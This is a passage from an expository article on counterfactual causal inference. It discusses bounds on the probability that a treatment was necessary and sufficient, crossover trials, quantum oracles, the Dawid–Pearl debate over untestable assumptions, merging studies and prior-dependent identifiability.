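The theorem concerns discrete variables and all models with the diagram, and it assumes that every probability is positive. It therefore doesn't cover cases where monotonicity is assumed or trials in which everyone recovers with treatment. Outside such cases, better experiments can only narrow the range for the PNS.

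### How much the bounds narrow

In the three-dose example, suppose that 30% of the people who chose no treatment recover. Given only trials of each dose and a survey, the fraction of the other 70% who would have recovered on the high dose could be anything from 0 to 1. If a trial that also records people's choices gives a = 0.2, that fraction is at most 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated the traffic example with three car colours and also allowed colour and tickets to share an unobserved cause. They generated 10,000 records for each dataset and repeated the simulation with five random models. One query was the probability that a driver who didn't get a ticket would have got one with a different colour. Counterfactual data clearly narrowed the range for this probability in all five models. For the direct effect, the range shrank to the true value.

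For binary treatments, their formulas exaggerate the gain from counterfactual randomisation, because the bounds they give for a trial combined with a survey don't use the survey's recovery rate among takers. For non-takers in survey A who didn't recover, these bounds allow anywhere from 0% to 100% to recover if treated. But we already know by subtraction that 30% of all non-takers would recover if treated, and 60% of non-takers didn't recover without treatment. The correct upper bound is therefore 0.3/0.6, or 50%, even without counterfactual randomisation.

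Another of their examples has the same problem but still makes a useful point. An officer in an addiction programme decides who gets counselling, and would send 85% of participants. The simulation assigns a benefit to counselling for each response type and bounds the average:

| Group | Average benefit of counselling |
|---|---|
| Everyone, from trial and survey | −1.3 to 1.6 |
| People the officer would send | −2.5 to −0.1 |
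| People the officer would not send | 5.7 to 11.6 |

The programme should do the opposite of what the officer would do. But weighting the last two rows by 0.85 and 0.15 gives almost exactly the first row, so the new data don't narrow the range for the whole population. Subtraction would also have given the recovery rates behind the last two rows, but the programme does need to record the officer's inclination for each new participant, since otherwise it can't tell which group she is in.

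In a related simulation from the 2025 paper, a social media user wants to stay within her daily limit, and the platform exploits her habits. She succeeds on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels like using, and on 70% if she picks one at random. If she notes her inclination and chooses the device that works best given it, she succeeds on 75% of days. If she also logs in on a random device before choosing, to see which advertisements appear, she succeeds on 80%.

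### Treating the same patient twice

A crossover trial gets around the limit only with further assumptions, even though each patient receives both treatments, one after the other, in a random order. Suppose our trial concerned a chronic pain that returns every month. Each patient has one month with treatment and one without, and 42% of patients recover only in the treated month. The PNS may differ from 0.42, because a patient's outcome in the untreated month may not match what would have happened without treatment in the treated month.

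This would be correct if each patient's response stayed the same from month to month. But suppose that every patient has a 60% chance of recovering in a treated month and a 30% chance in an untreated one, independently each month. The trial would again give 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, although the PNS within any single month could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

Crossover trials usually aim to estimate average effects, which requires much weaker assumptions. The main one is that there is no carry-over. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines a carry-over effect by comparing average outcomes in one period under two treatment sequences that differ only in an earlier period. Researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout, so that the first can wear off. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) shows that without carry-over, the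 treatment effect doesn't need to be the same in both periods.

*Unbiased and Efficient Estimation of Causal Treatment Effects in Cross-over Trials* (2022) considers a stricter assumption, that the data have the same distribution in every period. It notes that this conflicts with normal practice, since researchers balance the order of treatments because they expect periods to differ. Even this assumption isn't enough to determine the PNS, since the patients in our fluctuating example satisfy it.

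Researchers could check stability by giving some patients the same treatment in both months. If responses are stable, every patient will have the same result both times. In the fluctuating example, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of patients treated in both months would have the same result. But even if every patient's results matched, that wouldn't determine the PNS, because treatment in the first month might change which patients recover without it in the second month, but not how many. A trial can detect carry-over that changes the averages, but it can't rule out individual changes that cancel out.

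### Quantum oracles

*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, December 2025) avoids the limit by dropping the assumption that each unit receives one definite treatment value. The paper considers a device that applies an unknown function to its input. For a binary input and output, the four possible functions are our four response types, and the device draws one at random for each query. Ordinary inputs of 0 and 1 reveal only the two recovery rates.

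A quantum device can also accept a superposition, a state that combines 0 and 1. After the device has acted on an equal superposition, a joint measurement of input and output tests for one particular entangled state. The result is always positive for the "helped" function, never for "harmed", and positive a quarter of the time for the other two. The frequency of positive results is therefore

helped + (always + never)/4.

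This gives the equation our trial lacked. If h is the share harmed, the frequency for a device with the trial's recovery rates would be 0.475 + h/2. If that frequency were 0.535, h would be 0.12 and the PNS would be 0.42.

The method requires a mechanism that acts on the superposition without leaving a record of the input elsewhere. If the surroundings retain a record of whether the input was 0 or 1, the frequency is 0.325 for every value of h and no longer provides the extra information. The result therefore applies to suitable quantum devices but not to patients, who cannot be put into a superposition of treated and untreated.

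Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that such queries identify the joint distribution of the outcomes under any two inputs, however many values the inputs and outputs can take. The queries don't always identify the joint distribution under three inputs. Suppose inputs and outputs can be 0, 1 or 2. One device draws with equal probability from all 27 possible functions, and another draws with equal probability from only the nine of the form U + Sx, modulo 3. Independent queries can't distinguish the devices, but the probability that every output equals its input is 1/27 for the first and 1/9 for the second.

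The advantage may not be unique to quantum systems. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that the binary result also holds in Spekkens' toy theory, a model that reproduces some quantum effects using classical states that observers can only partly know.

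## Judging whether an assumption is justified

When no available experiment determines a counterfactual quantity, a researcher can report a range or add an assumption that selects one coupling. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) warned against adding such an assumption. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of one unit, so nobody can check an assumption about how they are related, even though the conclusions may depend on it.

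Dawid appealed to a principle he called Jeffreys's Law: if no observation could distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences. Our two models of the trial break this rule because one gives a PNS of 0.3 and the other gives 0.6. By Dawid's standard, a statistician shouldn't report either number as the answer.

Dawid's objection matters less for predicting a treatment's effect than for deciding whether the treatment caused an observed outcome. If I have a headache and wonder whether aspirin will help, I need only the recovery rates with and without it. I need the probability of necessity (PN) to judge whether aspirin I've already taken was responsible for my headache going away. Dawid accepted that this second kind of question is important, but held that the answer can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

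### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, answered that physical laws also make counterfactual claims. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, although nobody can run two currents through it at once. He also thought Dawid's warning defeated itself, because a conclusion's dependence on a supposedly untestable assumption matters only if the conclusion has practical consequences, and then we can test the assumption by seeing whether decisions based on it turn out well.

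For aspirin, Pearl proposed following the same people over several headaches to see whether those who recovered after taking it once were more likely than average to benefit the next time. He acknowledged that the test assumes people's characteristics stay the same, which he called testable in principle. But as in a crossover trial, repeated treatment can reveal only some changes in those characteristics.

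The argument about consequences is also incomplete. A court may award damages because it thinks an injury would probably not have occurred without a drug, but nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the court was right.

Pearl made a stronger argument when he said that we should restrict the questions we ask and leave the choice of models free. Balke and Pearl's bounds for trials in which some people ignore their assignment are an example. Dawid accepted these bounds, but Pearl pointed out that in the models that attain them, people have fixed responses, an idea Dawid rejected as "fatalistic". We can use these response types to calculate a bound on an average effect without believing that real people have fixed responses.

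Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017) use structural equations in *Causal Structure Learning* for ease of exposition. They consider any claim about the joint distribution of the noise under different interventions "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable", and their methods for finding a causal diagram don't depend on such a claim.

Shpitser and Pearl later made the restriction on questions precise with algorithms that test whether interventional data determine a counterfactual quantity. The PNS fails this test, and they name monotonicity as an assumption that would make it identifiable. So both sides agree that the trial alone doesn't give a single value for it. Both should accept bounds, since every model that fits the data gives the same interval, as Jeffreys's Law requires.

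Dawid took this route in his later work on the causes of observed effects, including the bounds that he, Musio and Murtas gave for Ann's aspirin in 2017. For the effects of causes, Dawid (2014) still preferred to do without potential responses or deterministic functions, which he considered harder to understand and use. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) describes a way to refute causal theories using data, without "metaphysical inputs".

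Pearl and Dawid came closer to agreeing about interventions. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) found Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with causal diagrams, but Dawid (2022) replied in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that Pearl had misunderstood parts of the framework.

Even for interventional claims, data can't refute a prediction if we use the result to decide which intervention took place. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a researcher, Sofia, who believes that A causes B. She predicts that setting B to 5 won't affect A. Her colleague does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If she counts an action as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, no result can refute her, even if B causes A. In a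 trial, we avoid this circularity by assuming beforehand that the coin toss directly affects only the treatment. A coupling requires a further assumption.

### When a decision depends on the coupling

Pearl and others proposed using counterfactual quantities to choose treatments for individual patients. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid responds that this approach is "dangerously misguided" and defends ordinary statistical decision theory, in which a doctor compares the outcomes she expects under each treatment. For that, she needs only the two recovery rates.

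Whether the coupling matters depends on how we weigh harm against benefit. In our trial, treatment helps a share 0.3 + h of patients and harms a share h. If we count each patient helped as +1 and each patient harmed as −1, the total is 0.3 for every h. If we instead count each patient harmed as −3, the total is 0.3 − 2h, which ranges from 0.3 to −0.3. Survey A narrows this range to between 0.2 and −0.2, so we still don't know whether to treat.

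Someone who cares only about how many people recover can therefore ignore h. But h matters to anyone who thinks it is worse to make a patient ill than to leave one ill, and they will have to decide under uncertainty or find a reason to prefer some values of h.

### Mechanism, test or convenience

Knowledge of the physical mechanism is the best reason to prefer one coupling over another. In the video-streaming example, an engineer can hold the network capacity fixed and vary the quality to check that downloads keep their rank. For a program that stores its random numbers, we can read the code. Medical knowledge is rarely this complete. For example, we may know how an antibiotic kills bacteria without knowing which patients will react badly to it.

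Other assumptions have consequences that data could contradict. Survey A contradicts monotonicity, and the job-training experiment contradicts the assumption that people keep their ranks. When an assumption passes a test, as monotonicity does in survey B, we should ask which violations the test would have missed. Whether an assumption is testable also depends on the available experiments. For example, cross-world independence becomes testable if someone can deliver the parts of a treatment separately.

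Researchers choose some couplings, such as Gumbel noise, a Gaussian copula and independent potential outcomes, mainly because they give definite answers and are easy to compute. A good fit to the trial data doesn't support any of them, because every coupling fits equally well. Researchers can repeat the analysis with other couplings, and if all of them lead to the same decision, the choice does no harm.

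How well a formula is supported depends on the application. Additive noise is a reasonable approximation for a boat in a current, but for blood pressure and pain it may be assumed only for convenience.

### Merging studies that measure different variables

Experiments on treatment and recovery alone cannot distinguish between the couplings that fit our trial, but a study of another cause of recovery sometimes can, even if it doesn't record treatment. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) examines when separate models of overlapping sets of variables can be combined into one.

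In the basic case, two independent binary causes X and Y affect a binary outcome Z, and there are no unobserved common causes. One dataset contains X and Z, and the other contains Y and Z. Two binary causes have four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from the causes to the outcome. Once we fix Y, each function reduces to one of the four response types for X. The shares of the 16 functions must reproduce the response types in both datasets. These requirements are linear, so a linear program gives the possible range for each type.

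In one of their examples, X is a treatment, Z is recovery, and the recovery rate is 50% with or without treatment. Two familiar models fit these rates, one in which treatment does nothing and one in which it helps half the patients and harms the other half. Y is a gene variant that 60% of people have, and a second study finds that nobody without it recovers. Since treatment is independent of the variant, the people without it include both treated and untreated patients. This 40% would therefore not recover with or without treatment.

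In the first study,

harmed + never = 0.5,

so treatment can harm at most 10% of people. Because the recovery rates are equal, it can also help at most 10%. The share whose outcome depends on treatment, which could previously be anything from 0 to 1, is now at most 0.2. The second study has refuted the model in which treatment changes everyone's outcome, although neither study measured treatment and the variant together.

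We can apply the same reasoning to our trial. If 35% of people lacked the variant and never recovered, then 0.4 − h would be at least 0.35. The share harmed, h, would therefore be at most 0.05, and the PNS would lie between 0.3 and 0.35. This would rule out independent potential outcomes, which imply a PNS of 0.42.

Most second studies are less informative. In Gresele and colleagues' simulations, merging reduced the range of possible models in at least 30% of random cases, sometimes by more than half. Merging studies in this way also can never refute monotonicity, even when it is false. Gresele and colleagues prove that if any models fit together, the ones in which each cause changes as few outcomes as possible do too. In our trial, that is the model in which treatment harms no one. A study that recorded all three variables could refute monotonicity if treatment lowered the recovery rate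 among people with the variant.

Gresele and colleagues suggest that a model in which treatment has a strong influence gains indirect support each time it remains possible after a merger. This is reasonable if the variable added in the merger had a good chance of ruling the model out. But models in which treatment has a weak influence will also have remained possible.

### If the outcome is a matter of chance

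So far, we have assumed that a treated patient has a definite outcome that would have occurred without treatment. Dawid called this assumption fatalistic because it seems to mean that each person is bound to respond in a certain way. Pearl replied that the noise includes everything that could affect the outcome, even events after the treatment, and not just facts about the person. On this view, randomness only reflects our ignorance of these conditions, except possibly in quantum phenomena.

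If some of the randomness is real, there may be no fact about how this patient would have fared without treatment. If there is no such fact, the PN is not a hidden share that better data could reveal, and we need another way to interpret the question.

Beckers' nondeterministic causal models, which he applied to language models, give counterfactual probabilities without assuming that each patient has both a treated and an untreated outcome. For a treated patient in our trial who recovered, under his rule we draw a new outcome from the untreated recovery rate of 0.3, so the probability that she would not have recovered without treatment is 0.7. Multiplying this by the treated recovery rate of 0.6 gives 0.42. Both results are the same as for independent potential outcomes. Beckers considers his rule suitable when the probabilities represent real chance, and Pearl's when they represent ignorance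 of a fixed mechanism.

The answer depends on which variables the model includes. Survey A shows that people who would choose treatment differ from those who wouldn't. If we add this preference to the model and draw new outcomes within each group, we get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for takers and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for non-takers. The average is 0.45, not 0.42. The rule gives the right answer only if the model includes every lasting difference between patients that affects their chances, which is hard to establish.

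Often only part of the noise is specific to the person. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, discuss a friend whose headache lasted longer than expected after she took aspirin. Suppose that similar headaches typically last four hours with one dose and two hours with a double dose, but hers lasted six hours with one. If her physiology made it last 50% longer, the best guess for the double dose is three hours. If the tablet contained too little aspirin, the best guess is two hours, because the double dose might have come from different, normal tablets.

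Mlodozeniec and colleagues criticise structural causal models for requiring the actual and hypothetical worlds to share all their noise. But such a model can include a separate noise variable for each tablet, so it can represent either answer. Which answer is right depends on why the headache lasted so long, and measuring the aspirin in tablets from the same batch would help determine the reason.

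### Assumptions that enter through a prior

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability theory is enough to answer causal questions. We write a joint distribution for the actual and hypothetical settings, including a prior for the unknown parameters, and then condition on the data. This requires us to state how the settings are related, but it doesn't give us evidence that the relationship we state is correct.

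Suppose we consider all combinations of the four response-type shares equally likely before the trial. After a very large trial, we know the two recovery rates, but every h from 0 to 0.3 is still equally likely. The PNS has a mean of 0.45 and a 95% probability interval from about 0.31 to 0.59, and adding more patients won't narrow the interval. A prior that makes the potential outcomes independent gives exactly 0.42, and one that excludes harm gives exactly 0.3. These inferences conflict in the way Jeffreys's Law forbids, so a narrow interval may reflect the prior more than the trial.

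*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) defines identification relative to a chosen prior over structural causal models, a class of estimators, a margin of error and a confidence level. A query counts as identifiable if some estimator in the class falls within the margin of error of the true value with probability at least equal to the confidence level.

By this definition, whether the PNS in our trial is identifiable depends on the prior and the margin. If the recovery rates are known and every h is equally likely, a guess of 0.45 is always within 0.15 of the truth, but within 0.05 only a third of the time. If the prior excludes harm, the PNS is known exactly. The definition is useful for planning a study if researchers report the prior with the result.

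Bynum and colleagues search for an estimator by training neural networks on simulated datasets for which they know the true effects. In one experiment, an unobserved trait changed how strongly each unit responded to treatment. With 100 observations, the networks could estimate the average effect for units with the same covariate. They could estimate a unit's own effect only when the data also included outcomes for the same units under the opposite treatment, which a simulator can supply but a trial can't. Pairing each unit with a different one that had the same covariate and the opposite treatment didn't help.

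A failed search doesn't prove that the data leave the query undetermined. Even with the counterfactual data, one type of network explained 89% of the variation in individual effects, while another explained only 47%. Larger datasets sometimes made the estimates of individual effects much worse.

A successful search does not justify the prior either. CAFE, for example, was trained only on models with additive noise. Researchers can test how much such a choice matters by adding training models that produce the same trial data but reverse the noise. If the predictions change, they depended on an assumption about the mechanism that the trial could not have established.
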